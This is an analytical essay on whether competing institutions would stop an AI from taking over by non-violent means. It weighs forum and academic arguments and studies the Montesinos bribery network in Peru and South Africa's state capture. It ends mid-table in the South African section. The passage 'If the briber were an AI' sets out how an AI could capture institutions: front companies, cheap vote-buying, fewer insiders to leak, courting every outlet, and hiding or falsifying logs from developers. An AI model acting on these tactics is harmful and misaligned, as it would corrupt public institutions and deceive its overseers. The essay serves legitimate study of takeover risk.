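# Institutional pluralism as an obstacle to AI takeover without force

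## The argument that competing institutions would stop an AI

Institutional pluralism is the division of power among many independent, often competing organisations, such as governments, courts, companies, banks, newspapers and political parties. Some people cite it as a reason for optimism about artificial intelligence. They argue that an AI system that set out to control human affairs would have to get past all of these organisations, and that each would resist the capture of any other because it might be next. Critics reply that institutions often fail to notice the capture of another institution, or profit from it, and that an AI can set rivals against each other.

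Power is fairly widely spread now. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. But the spread is uneven. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to the same overview. Many of them live under governments with few domestic rivals.

### Terms and origins

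Takeover without force means that an AI gains lasting control over humanity's decisions through persuasion, money, deception and control of institutions, without using violence itself. Many published takeover scenarios involve weapons instead. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) lists three ways an AI might defeat the world's armed forces: seize their arsenal, build one of its own, or threaten and cajole leaders into standing down. Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, doubts all three, partly because soldiers keep most military equipment under physical guard and off the internet. That protection does little for a ministry or a bank, which depends on documents, payments and trust, because an AI that can write, pay and persuade already has the tools to influence it.

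A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect human-level AI to be misaligned by default, and therefore to end up competing strategically with people. The most relevant systems here are AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. These tools let them open accounts, send messages and hire people.

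An institution is captured when it keeps its formal role but serves an outside interest instead of its purpose. A captured regulator still holds hearings and issues licences, but it favours the firm it is supposed to regulate. A check is an institution that can expose, block or punish another's abuse of power, so whoever captures a check gains the use of its powers and also removes an opponent.

James Madison gave the pluralist idea its classic political form in *The Federalist*, the 1787–88 essays defending the proposed US Constitution. In Federalist 10 he argued that a large republic contains so many factions that an oppressive majority will seldom form, and that people who share a bad motive will struggle to discover their strength and act together. In Federalist 51 he applied similar reasoning to public offices. He wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", meaning that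 the officials in each branch of government need both the legal means and the personal motive to resist the other branches.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith applied this idea to markets in *American Capitalism* (1952). He used the term "countervailing power" for the ability of one organised interest to limit another, as a court limits a ministry or a buyer limits a seller. He held that concentrated power on one side of a market tends to produce an organised opponent on the other, as big manufacturers faced big retail chains and big employers faced unions. He also held that weak groups could often organise only with the state's help.

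Madison argued that a republic's size and variety make it hard for an oppressive faction to act in unison, but they make it just as hard for the faction's victims. He could accept that because his would-be oppressors were also a crowd of people who had to find and trust each other. A single AI running in thousands of copies might not have that difficulty coordinating.

### The argument in steps

Broken into parts, the pluralist argument makes five claims about what follows when an AI captures an institution.

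1. Other institutions lose by it.
2. They notice, and recognise the capture for what it is.
3. They have reason to act: resisting pays them better than waiting, staying out or joining in.
4. They have the means to act, such as legal powers, money, evidence or an audience.
5. They act in time, before the capture has spread too far to undo.

Any one of these can fail while the rest hold. The least obvious weak point is harm to neighbouring institutions, which sounds like part of the definition of capture. A captured institution can benefit its neighbours instead. A bank whose lending decisions an AI steers might offer a newspaper cheap credit, and a party that follows the AI's advice might win seats for its coalition partners. If an AI shared its gains widely enough among organisations, few powerful ones would be worse off, even if citizens ended up with less say.

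Capture is easy to miss because it leaves an institution's outward form unchanged. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a case that is even harder to detect in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state because machines replace them in one role after another, without any coordinated bid for power by the machines. People would not necessarily see this and organise against it, they argue, since pressure on one part of society spreads to the others. Citizens might try to use the state to protect their economic position, while the companies that gain from replacing them spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. A misaligned AI that did want power could hide within such a trend, because each new concession to it would look like an ordinary cost saving.

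An institution can also recognise the harm and still have no good reason to act. If twenty organisations each lose a little, each may prefer that another pay for the lawsuit and face the reprisals. Divide and rule, which means keeping opponents from uniting by rewarding some, threatening others or feeding their distrust of each other, works mainly by changing these incentives. A contract for one ministry and a threat to another's budget change what each stands to gain from resistance, without reducing the total harm. Incentives can also shift more slowly. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, which needs its citizens less than a state funded by taxes on their wages.

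An institution may want to stop an AI but lack the means. A regulator, for example, may know what is happening but lack jurisdiction, staff or proof that would stand up in court. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra 2026) argues that people will increasingly have to rely on AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Auditors, for instance, may need AI to deal with subtler fraud in far higher volumes. If this is right, the defenders' main tool will be the same kind of system as the one they are defending against. That raises the danger of correlated failure, in which several checks fail together because they share something, such as an adviser, a source of information or an AI model.

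Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, doubts that checks which evolved over centuries at human speed will still work at AI speed. In an interview introduced by Zershaaneh Qureshi, she asks whether someone with a vast and fast AI workforce could bypass them altogether. Steckler, by contrast, argues that physical constraints slow a takeover, since replacing an army's equipment takes decades and gives everyone time to grow wary. His argument is strong for military equipment but applies only weakly to institutions, because capturing them requires no factories. Even a slow takeover might not prompt a response in time. A court that would have struck down a sudden seizure of powers may let the same powers be taken one at a time, because no single transfer seems worth a constitutional crisis.

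In its strongest form, the pluralist argument is that many mediocre checks can together make a good system. Suppose that for any one institution each of the five steps holds with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that this institution mounts a timely defence is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such institutions, all independent of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67¹⁰, or about 98%.

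The 98% chance of stopping the AI falls if either of two assumptions changes. If stopping it takes five of the ten institutions instead of one, the chance is about 20%. If one institution is still enough but all ten learn of the capture from a single source, so that they either all notice or all miss it, the chance is about 80%, and adding institutions cannot raise it above that. The figures are invented, but they show that the dispute is about whether one honest check is enough and whether the checks are independent.

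### The defenders' case

Roko, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate on AI risk takes place, made one of the most direct statements of the pluralist view. It was a response to *The Problem*, an August 2025 post in which staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like current methods. Roko objected that the post misunderstands how the world works. In Roko's view, outcomes have for thousands of years come from systems of interacting agents (markets, bureaucracies, social networks and religions), not from gods or kings, and no single AI will run things either. Roko predicted that there will be dozens or hundreds of AI designs, each running in very many copies, grouped into firms that compete for customers.

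On this view, a misaligned AI firm would face every other AI firm in the world, plus AI-backed governments that want to keep normal property rights, rather than a defenceless humanity. Roko imagines a cat food company that stops making cat food and attempts a military coup, so that it can own all the world's resources and turn them into cat food. Competitors still working on new flavours and better marketing would take its customers. The state bodies that prevent coups would defeat it, because they specialise in doing so and start with far more resources.

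Roko also denies that safety depends on the good intentions of each AI. Most people work for pay and not out of pure devotion to the job, and the economy functions anyway. Roko writes in the comment that "Firms made out of misaligned agents can be more aligned than the agents themselves", and that economies can be more aligned than firms. Roko therefore wants AI to spread through the economy under the property rules that people already use, and regards attempts to slow it down or centralise it as dangerous because they would increase the advantage of whoever moves first.

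The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion by considering law and competition. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), he expects something like "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AIs and the best AI in each area has many similarly able competitors. In this scenario, an AI's actions reflect roughly the values that its makers and customers choose. Ordinary use constantly reveals those values, and tests in unusual situations reveal more. The makers and customers mostly bear the consequences when something goes wrong, so they have good reason to monitor their AIs.

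Hanson thus addresses whether anyone would notice a takeover and have reason to act, the points on which the argument most needs support. He grants that competition sometimes leads firms to cheat customers in ways they can't see, or to hurt everyone slightly, as with pollution, but he considers such cases rare. They may be rare among the products of today's firms, but a takeover without force would combine both kinds of harm. His premise that competitors are similarly able fits the industry as Cotra described it in June 2026, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of each other. She thinks this position would become especially precarious if AI began to accelerate its own development.

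The third defence comes from *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026 on how a very small group of people might use AI to take control of humanity's future. In it, nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control at about 23%. Routes led by the head of an AI company alone contribute only about 8%. The main reason nonplus gives is that the company's home government would notice the firm's growing power and be able to use its own powers to halt it.

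The estimate is of limited use to a pluralist. The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The 8% therefore measures the risk from ambitious executives whose AI obeys them, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the risk from misaligned AI. Police can find and arrest an executive, but a misaligned AI might serve the company and the government at once, and it would not need to appear as a rival to either. The numbers are also rough, because nonplus combined gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings.

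The other feature is that most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company and an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. So the government, which makes a company unlikely to take power alone, is also the company's most useful partner. Whether a government restrains the company or helps it depends on what the company can offer, and an AI that wanted influence would have good reason to improve the offer.

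### Replies and counter-replies

Another commenter in the thread said that LessWrong readers underrate Roko's argument, but rejected it on two grounds. The first is that the many AIs may be copies of a few models that secretly share a goal. Firms and markets work because the people in them want different things. Two copies of a system that cares only about paperclips would have no conflicting goals, so the firms that employ them would only appear to compete. The second is that people could not hold a vastly superior AI to account. Two AI advisers might agree on every prediction that anyone can check within three months but disagree on what a decision will bring in five years, and a human client would have no way to tell which of them to trust.

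Roko answered both. People also form cliques that hire their own kind and drain a company, and the remedy is to identify and exclude them. This should be possible because schemers who coordinate only moderately well tend to give themselves away early. Trust can rest on AIs' track records, and most claims can eventually be checked with some time and resources. Before anyone builds wildly superhuman AI, people will have AI guardians that look after their interests as lawyers and financial advisers do now. Even guardians that hated their client could be safe if there were several of them and the client rewarded whichever one reported another's betrayal and deleted the offender. Roko wrote that all of this works as long as the AIs' "coordination cost is high".

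The argument depends on that condition, and the exchange ended on it. The critic thought that collusion among AIs would be far worse than collusion among people, especially once the AIs were much smarter. Roko replied that only relative strength counts, because power always depends on which faction coordinates better, but conceded that it was unclear whether a world of mixed human and AI factions would be better or worse in this respect than a purely human one. This is a much weaker claim than the one Roko began with. It makes safety depend on whether the human side can unite faster than the AI side, without establishing which is more likely.

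*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has since provided some evidence on whether groups improve on their members. It found that a team of AI agents working towards a common goal can get more done than a single agent but behave worse, even when developers have given each member alignment training. Roko said only that firms *can* be more aligned than their members, which remains possible but does not happen automatically. A firm also answers to courts and customers, so the finding is more relevant to how Roko's firms work internally than to the market around them.

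Another commenter made the thread's most damaging reply on takeover without force, arguing that an AI does not need a coup. Economic agents much smarter than today's firms, the commenter said, could dispossess ordinary people by means that the present system accepts, such as manipulative advertising, contracts with small print, regulatory capture and lobbying to rewrite the laws. The cat food company loses because it openly breaks the law. If it had spent the same money on legislators and a few newspapers, the bodies that specialise in preventing coups would have had no reason to act. The commenter cited enclosure in England, where landowners took over common land and the government put down those who resisted. A defender answered that agricultural productivity rose and that living standards eventually improved for all classes. Both can be true, but the defender's answer concerns total wealth,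 while the peasants complained that the institutions which might have protected them sided with the landowners. Roko accepted that an elite with AI might take things from everyone else, but objected that this is a different danger from a war of AIs against humans.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI dispute that rivalry among AIs would keep people safe. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they first doubt that there will be many comparable superhuman AIs. One system might pull ahead of the rest, or several might build a common successor to represent their combined goals. Even if AIs did form a society with property and law, Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason it would include humans. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he will rob his neighbours. Similarly, AIs could respect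 each other's property and ignore ours without being inconsistent or damaging their reputation among themselves.

They add a technical reason to expect this. AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that other AIs can verify their honesty, or jointly supervise the construction of a third AI that both trust. Humans cannot take part in such deals because they could not tell a sound proposal from a swindle. Legal title would not protect humans much either. They compare the situation to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. No one can say when that arrangement would end or what would replace it, but it is a safe guess that humans would soon hold nearly all the real power.

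Roko grants that a property system could treat humans as farm animals, but reasonably thinks it would be very hard to reach by small steps from the present one, in which people own nearly everything and every AI firm begins under human law. Pensioners and the idle rich, for example, keep their property without working. Critics replied that pensioners are safe because workers expect to grow old themselves and because people who cannot work often have relatives who care about them. Neither reason would apply to an AI. Slavery and laws that denied married women property also show that whole groups can live under a working legal order and own nothing.

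Salib and Goldstein take a position between the camps. They model humans and misaligned AIs as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They propose giving AIs basic private-law rights, such as the right to make contracts, so that AIs have something to lose from conflict. The proposal implies that the rule of law does not yet protect people in the way Roko and Hanson describe, because an AI that cannot own anything has no stake in property rights. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that AIs can get what they need from treaties with each other. Whether they can depends again on how much humans still have to offer.

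The strength of the pluralist argument depends largely on how capable the AI is. The comparison with mice and hens assumes minds so far above ours that people have nothing to trade and no way to resist. The argument, including Hanson's and Roko's points, is strongest against an AI that is only as good as a skilled team of lobbyists, lawyers and hackers, but works faster and in more places at once. Human institutions would still control budgets, courts, police and the power supply. This is also the level of capability for which history offers a comparison, since people with money and secret information have captured institutions before, while other institutions watched and had the power to stop them.

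### Four questions

Real cases can be compared by asking the same four questions of each.

The answer to "Who noticed?" should name the people or organisations and say when each of them knew. A junior clerk might spot a capture in the first year and the public might learn of it only in the ninth, and these two discoveries test the system in different ways.

The question of who had reason to act covers the harm and the incentive. It includes which institutions had reason to look away or to help the intruder, and what that help cost.

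*Who could act?* An institution needs both the means to act and enough time to use them, so a prosecutor with full powers who receives the file after the money has gone does not qualify. The answers to these three questions may also be three different institutions. Journalists may notice, competitors may have the motive, and a ministry that has neither noticed nor has a motive may hold the only legal power. Legal action then depends on whether the ministry learns what is happening and gains a motive to intervene.

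Rivalry between institutions can hinder a takeover or help it. Competition can drive a newspaper to expose what a regulator missed, or an opposition party to demand an inquiry. It can also lead a government to defend its national champion against foreign critics, or one faction to accept the intruder's help against another. Both effects can occur in the same case, so judging whom rivalry helped requires establishing which came first and which settled the outcome.

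## Peru in the 1990s: what it cost to buy each check

During the 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos, intelligence chief to Peruvian President Alberto Fujimori, bribed legislators, judges and broadcasters while elections, courts and private media continued to operate. He kept records of the payments, which can be used to compare what each institutional check cost him.

Fujimori was a political novice with no established party when he won the presidency in 1990. Peru had hyperinflation and was fighting Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency. He came to rely on Montesinos, a former officer whom the army had expelled on charges of selling secret documents to the United States. As de facto head of the National Intelligence Service (SIN), Montesinos linked Fujimori to the army, which had lost its prestige.

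The takeover in Peru relied partly on force. In April 1992 Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution, which he could do because the army backed him and sent a tank to the steps of Congress. The closure also gave him control over the judges. The military had therefore already weakened the institutions that Montesinos bribed. Elections resumed, but Montesinos ran death squads, and the people he offered money knew that the state could hurt them if they refused.

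### What Montesinos paid

*How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) reconstructs the bribes Montesinos paid from 1998 to 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term. The evidence comes largely from Montesinos himself, who demanded signed receipts, drew up contracts and secretly filmed his negotiations. The films gave him a hold over everyone who took his money. They also protected him from dismissal, because he could use them to destroy Fujimori.

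Each legislator who agreed to change sides signed a receipt, a letter asking to join Fujimori's party and a written promise of loyalty. One congressman promised to take instructions from Montesinos for a full five-year term. The owners of Channel 2, a large television station, signed a contract in November 1999 that paid them $500,000 a month. In return they agreed to go over each day's news with Montesinos before broadcasting it and to get his written approval before airing any interview with a candidate. He could also bar any journalist from the air. No court would have enforced such a contract, so Montesinos paid in monthly instalments and had staff transcribe the news around the clock to check that the owners complied.

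| Check | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition legislators | $5,000–20,000 each | Under $300,000 | 10 of 69 for a majority |
| Judges | $5,000–10,000 each in the higher courts | About $250,000, partly a guess | 3 of 5 on the Supreme Court |
| Television | $500,000–1.5 million for each of the largest channels | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

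The figures for judges are the weakest. Receipts account for only about $100,000 a month, and McMillan and Zoido assumed the rest for 26 judges whom another author had named as bribed without giving amounts. In another version of the paper from the same month, they put the legislators' total at under $400,000 and the pay of a bribed Supreme Court judge at around $25,000 a month. The totals also leave out favours such as cars, promotions, help with lawsuits and government advertising. They may not match the spending in any single month, since the known television contracts ran from November 1999 to April 2000 and the legislators signed theirs in April and May 2000. The main comparison still holds, because television cost more than seven times as much as the legislators even on the higher estimate for them.

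### Majorities and holdouts

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change parties and another five to stay where they were and inform on their colleagues. He could ignore the other 52. Having two more votes than he needed also kept the price down, because no single member could demand more money by threatening to end the majority. He didn't need to bribe every judge either, since three of the five Supreme Court judges could decide a case, and in the lower courts he had some power to send a sensitive case to a friendly judge.

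Television has no such threshold, because one channel can broadcast the story even if four others stay silent. McMillan and Zoido point out that each owner could therefore wreck the arrangement alone, however many others Montesinos had bought, and could charge accordingly. Ernesto Schutz of Channel 5 told Montesinos that he needed at least $12 million. Montesinos offered $9 million, and Schutz replied that he could not manage on that, according to *Camera Has Turned on Peru's TV Stations*, a newspaper article on the tapes.

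An outsider can capture a legislature or a court by controlling a majority of its members, even if many others stay honest, but capturing a free press requires silencing every outlet that could reach the public. Pluralists who argue that one honest institution is enough are therefore relying on checks like the press, and the honest members of a captured court or congress depend on them too. Montesinos had the main television channels and most tabloids in his pay, so he could keep the public from hearing honest judges and slander any who spoke out. He boasted that when an opposition presidential candidate held a press conference, no television channel showed it, so in effect it "never existed".

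### How to buy a committee for almost nothing

Montesinos paid most of his legislators more than their official salaries. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007) shows that under certain conditions an outsider can control a vote while paying almost nothing, even if every voter opposes the measure.

Suppose that five committee members decide by majority and that each loses 10 if a measure passes. A briber offers each of them 11 for a yes vote that proves decisive and 0.01 for a yes vote that does not. A member who thinks through what the other four might do faces these payoffs:

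| Yes votes among the other four | Result | Payoff from voting yes | Payoff from voting no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Fails either way | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | This member decides | −10 + 11 = 1 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | Passes either way | −10 + 0.01 = −9.99 | −10 |

In every row, a member is better off voting yes, so all five do. The measure needs only three votes, so no single vote is decisive and the briber never owes anyone 11. The briber pays 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 in total, and the members together lose almost 50. A single official with the same preferences would have demanded more than 10, so under these conditions adding decision-makers makes the decision cheaper to corrupt.

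The members may see the trap and still fall into it, because even if they all promise each other to vote no, each can gain 0.01 by breaking the promise. They need an enforceable agreement. Dal Bó suggests that political parties can provide one, since a disciplined party can punish members who sell their votes.

The scheme also requires the briber to see how each member voted, because otherwise the briber can't tell whose vote was decisive. Under a secret ballot, the briber can reward only the result and must fully compensate three of the five members, at a cost of just over 30. The cruder approach of offering a fixed sum for each yes vote costs the same. A unanimity rule makes every yes vote decisive and raises the cost to at least 50. The almost free version also fails if the members can switch to unanimity after they hear the offers. The briber may still succeed, though, by fully compensating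 as few as one member to block the switch.

The scheme also requires members to trust the briber to pay 11 if it ever falls due, and to care only about the outcome, not about their own part in it. If being seen to vote yes would bring each member a loss of 4, through shame or angry constituents, the briber has to cover that loss for all five, which costs about 20. A rival briber can also ruin the scheme, although the scheme may survive if joining the contest costs the rival anything.

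Secrecy hides a representative's vote from constituents as well as from the briber. Dal Bó therefore favours secret ballots in general elections, where voters answer only to themselves, and public votes in legislatures whose constituents are well informed and ready to punish a bad vote.

The Peruvian legislators were far from this ideal case for a briber. They changed parties in public, and Montesinos had to pay them real money to make up for it. But he bought more of them than he needed, and *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* suggests why that helped. In the paper's model, bribing a large majority makes each member less likely to be decisive and so willing to accept less. The paper gives the example of the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who apparently tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury.

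This saving was not available with broadcasters. Keeping a story off the air requires every channel to agree, so any one owner can defeat the attempt by refusing.

### Whether price measures strength

McMillan and Zoido conclude from the prices that television was the strongest check on the Peruvian government. They reason by revealed preference, inferring how much people value something from what they give up for it.

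They give two reasons for television's high price. The first is each owner's bargaining power. The second is television's strength as a check, which comes from its ability to turn private suspicion into common knowledge. A citizen who learns of a crime by the government may stay at home for fear of protesting alone. If the crime is broadcast, she learns that everyone else knows about it too, which makes it safer to act. On this account, courts and legislatures draw much of their force from the threat of public exposure, which television carries out.

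We cannot tell these reasons apart by looking at the prices. If Montesinos had needed a single judge's consent for everything, that judge might have cost as much as a television station. If Peru had had fifty equally popular channels, each might have been cheap, but buying all of them might have been ruinous. The price of bribing someone therefore depends on how many others the buyer can turn to. It also depends on the seller's wealth, since a few thousand dollars a month would hardly tempt the owner of a television station. McMillan and Zoido find wealth an incomplete explanation, partly because the owners were deeply in debt, which should have made them cheaper.

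Earlier coercion also distorts the comparison. In 1995 Fujimori introduced "provisional" judges whom the government could dismiss, and by 1997 they made up 73% of the judiciary. Judges who feared dismissal and had little independence to give up could probably be bribed for less. The bribe receipts begin later, so they leave out part of what it took to capture the courts.

Coercion also lowered the price of controlling television coverage. Baruch Ivcher, an Israeli-born Peruvian citizen, owned most of Channel 2, which in 1997 reported on torture by the SIN and on Montesinos's unexplained income. Ivcher later said that he had turned down $19 million for a government veto over the station's news. The Interior Ministry stripped him of his citizenship, which disqualified him from owning a channel, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. The other owners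 could see that Ivcher had lost his citizenship and his station after refusing. The government, in turn, faced protests in Lima, a critical resolution in the US House of Representatives and a case before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, after which Fujimori withdrew Peru from the court's jurisdiction.

The Ivcher affair also weakens the claim that television mattered more than the courts. McMillan and Zoido argue that control of the media was valuable to Montesinos by itself, while control of the judiciary added value only if he also controlled the media. Yet he got Channel 2 through a court. An independent judge could have left a large critical station on the air, in which case Montesinos would not have controlled the media at all.

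The bribes are good evidence of how hard each check was to capture and of what Montesinos feared, but weaker evidence of what each check could do, because he could be wrong. He dismissed *El Comercio*, a respected Lima daily, because it printed only 80,000 copies, and said he was worried instead about Channel 4, which reached two million people. He never paid anything to Channel N (Canal N), a small cable station that the owners of *El Comercio* had launched in 1999.

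### How the regime fell

Many people knew or suspected the corruption long before the public had proof. Ivcher's reporters had uncovered much of it in 1997. In February 2000 *El Comercio* accused Fujimori's coalition of forging more than a million signatures to register him as a candidate, and prosecutors soon charged the newspaper with misusing public funds a decade earlier. Without documents, an accurate charge of bribery was hard to tell from an ordinary political insult. Fujimori's main opponent, Alejandro Toledo, accused Alberto Kouri, a congressman elected on Toledo's ticket, of taking $160,000 to change sides. NNBW's *Secret video thrusts Peru spy chief into political scandal* reports that Kouri sued him for slander.

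An earlier leak ended in violence. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) reports in *Attacks on the Press 2000* (2001) that in May 2000 the columnist Fabián Salazar received five videos from a source close to the SIN. They apparently showed Montesinos meeting the heads of the electoral authorities. Salazar phoned his secretary to ask her to go with him to election observers from the Organization of American States. Within ten minutes four men were in his office. By his account, they bound and beat him, cut his wrist with a saw to make him name his source, and set the office on fire. Media close to the government disputed the story, but CPJ's sources thought the attackers were probably after his information. Salazar escaped and later left Peru, and the public did not see the videos.

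The next leak reached the opposition in Congress. On 14 September 2000, Fernando Olivera, Luis Iberico and Fujimori's former wife, Susana Higuchi, all members of a small anti-corruption party, played a tape at a press conference in a Lima hotel. It showed Montesinos handing Kouri $15,000 to join the government's side. Montesinos had two paid informants in the party, but the informants did not stop its release. He had previously paid Channel 9 $50,000 to dismiss two journalists, including Iberico.

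How the tape left the SIN is still unclear. McMillan and Zoido credit Olivera with obtaining it and say nobody knows how it left Montesinos's office. Montesinos later complained that his opponents had paid a public official $100,000 for it. Iberico, who spoke of obtaining the tape himself, replied that nothing irregular had happened and that he had acted in the interests of the state (Congreso del Perú press note, *Es paradójico que Montesinos se manifieste sobre obtención de vídeos que terminaron*, 2004). If Montesinos was right about the payment, his opponents brought him down by bribing one of his own people for a fifteenth of what he paid Channel 4 each month.

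Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down and warned them that they would fall with him. Channel N, which had only tens of thousands of viewers because most Peruvians could not afford the subscription, showed the tape repeatedly. The bigger channels then began to show it too. McMillan and Zoido suggest that by then too many people had seen or heard of the tape for those channels to keep ignoring it. Kouri helped to spread the story by going on television to say that the money was a personal loan.

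The government collapsed in less than ten weeks, whereas in South Africa exposing state capture would take years. Two days after the broadcast, Fujimori promised to dismantle the SIN and hold new elections in which he would not run. Montesinos fled to Panama later that month. On 20 November, after the opposition had won control of Congress, Fujimori faxed his resignation from a Tokyo hotel. Congress rejected the resignation and declared him morally unfit for office.

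Rivalry at first helped Montesinos. The opposition was split among several parties, which gave him many people he could bribe separately, and he used a quarrel among shareholders to take Channel 2 from Ivcher. In March 2000, prosecutors also tried to hand *El Comercio* to minority shareholders who supported Fujimori, but the case failed. After the tape came out, rivalry helped his opponents. Opposition politicians had good reason to publicise it, and once one station had the story, its competitors stood to lose viewers and credibility by ignoring it.

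One free broadcaster, Channel N, was enough to break the silence, but only because someone inside or close to the network had leaked the evidence. The politicians who held the tape also needed a station willing to show it. Salazar had videos in May but never got them to an outlet or to the election observers.

### If the briber were an AI

Montesinos's network included more than 1,400 people. He employed staff to tap telephones, watch hidden cameras, transcribe broadcasts and keep the accounts, and his bookkeeper later became one of the main sources on his finances. An AI could do most of this work itself, so it would need far fewer employees who could betray it.

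Reducing the number of insiders can make a leak much less likely, even if the scheme's ability to deceive outsiders doesn't improve. Suppose each insider independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking serious evidence in a given year. With 1,400 insiders, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 75%. With 50, it is about 5%. The figures are invented, and real leaks are not independent, since one often encourages others.

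The people who take the bribes are harder to replace than the staff. A legislator or station owner who accepts money knows it and can confess. An AI might limit the damage by working through front companies, so that each recipient thinks he is dealing with an ordinary lobbying firm. His confession would then expose only that deal. The Kouri tape was damaging because it showed the intelligence chief himself counting out the cash.

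An AI might also come closer than a human briber to carrying out the cheap scheme in Dal Bó's model, which ties offers to decisive votes. Dal Bó notes that such offers are hard to explain quickly and safely, and may provoke argument. An AI could talk privately and at length with each member of hundreds of committees and adapt the offer to each. It would still have to make its promises believable, and a secret ballot would hinder it as much as it would anyone else.

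In other respects an AI would start from a weaker position than Montesinos. He drew on a secret state budget and could call on ministries and judges to punish people who refused him. An AI without such an office would have to find the money and move it through banks that keep records. It would also need a human official to punish people who refused, and that accomplice might panic and talk. The AI's activity could also leave logs for its developers to inspect, although a capable system might hide or falsify them.

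McMillan and Zoido propose breaking up corrupt networks by offering whistleblowers immunity and cash rewards. Such offers can achieve less as networks involve fewer people, and investigators will depend more on financial records, system logs and perhaps other AIs. Roko's idea of rewarding AIs that report one another is a similar remedy, but it works only if the AIs do not share a goal.

An AI might also avoid Montesinos's mistake of neglecting Channel N. He met the television owners every day and had little time for outlets with small audiences. A system running in thousands of copies could court every cable station and local paper in the country. Money might still have failed with Channel N, because the family that had controlled *El Comercio* since 1898 may have valued the paper's reputation too highly to sell it.

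## South Africa, 2009 to 2018: capture exposed by the checks that survived

Under President Jacob Zuma, a family of businessmen, the Guptas, gained influence over South African cabinet posts, state companies and law enforcement without military force. Parliament stayed open, judges stayed independent, newspapers stayed critical and the governing party could still lose elections. This makes South Africa a better test of the pluralist argument than Peru. The independent institutions exposed the capture of the state and helped to end it, but they took about seven years.

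South Africans call the affair "state capture". Much of the detailed evidence comes from a judicial commission of inquiry chaired by Raymond Zondo, a Constitutional Court judge who later became chief justice. *Commissions, Corruption and State Capture* (February and Mirzoyev, 2024) reproduces the commission's definition, in which a small group, with collaborators inside and outside the state, conspired to redirect public resources for its own gain, largely through strategic appointments, dismissals and changes to procurement.

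### Control through appointments

Ajay, Atul and Rajesh Gupta moved from India to South Africa in the 1990s and built up interests in computers, mining and the media. Judith February (2019) writes in *State capture* that they appear to have met Zuma in 2002. A Gupta company made Zuma's son Duduzane a director in 2008, shortly after Zuma became leader of the African National Congress (ANC), which has governed since 1994.

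Montesinos had to buy legislators and broadcasters one at a time, but the Guptas could reach many institutions through Zuma, because the president chose the ministers and the ministers had wide power over the boards of state companies. Zuma and his ministers could replace officials who refused to cooperate. A review in The Conversation of the commission's findings gives two examples. Zuma dismissed Barbara Hogan, the minister responsible for state companies, after she resisted his choice of chief executive for Transnet, the state transport company. Riaz Saloojee, who ran the state arms maker Denel, refused bribes and lost his position after a later minister installed a more pliable board.

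The same review attributes R41 billion of tainted contracts to Transnet, or 72% of the total, which implies about R57 billion overall. Eskom, the electricity company, bought coal from Tegeta, a Gupta mining firm, at R470 a ton when it paid about R231 on average. It also paid Tegeta more than R659 million in advance. Tegeta was then about R600 million short of what it needed to buy Optimum, a loss-making coal company that supplied Eskom. The Public Protector concluded that Eskom's advance appeared to have covered the shortfall.

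The capture also reached the bodies that should have investigated such deals. The Zondo Commission's *State Capture Established* describes how Tom Moyane was appointed to head the tax service, experienced staff were removed and compliance units were broken up. Another of the commission's volumes, *The Public Funds Diverted to the Gupta Enterprise*, covers Zuma's removal of the national head of prosecutions, Mxolisi Nxasana. Zuma's allies also placed supporters in the police and intelligence services. A second article in The Conversation explains that these appointees could shield politicians from investigation and help to discredit Zuma's rivals within the ANC.

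The courts, the large commercial banks, and several newspapers and campaign groups stayed outside this network. So did the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, who investigated complaints against the government. The constitution gave her a single non-renewable seven-year term, so no one could pressure her by threatening not to reappoint her.

### Seven years, or twenty-three months

| Date | Event | Time until Zuma resigned |
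|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | The *Mail & Guardian* newspaper questions spending on Zuma's private home at Nkandla | 8 years 2 months |
| Early 2011 | Cosatu, a trade union federation, voices concern about the Guptas' influence | About 7 years |
| April 2013 | A plane carrying guests to a Gupta wedding lands at an air force base | 4 years 10 months |
| March 2014 | Madonsela reports that Zuma benefited unduly from building work at Nkandla | 3 years 11 months |
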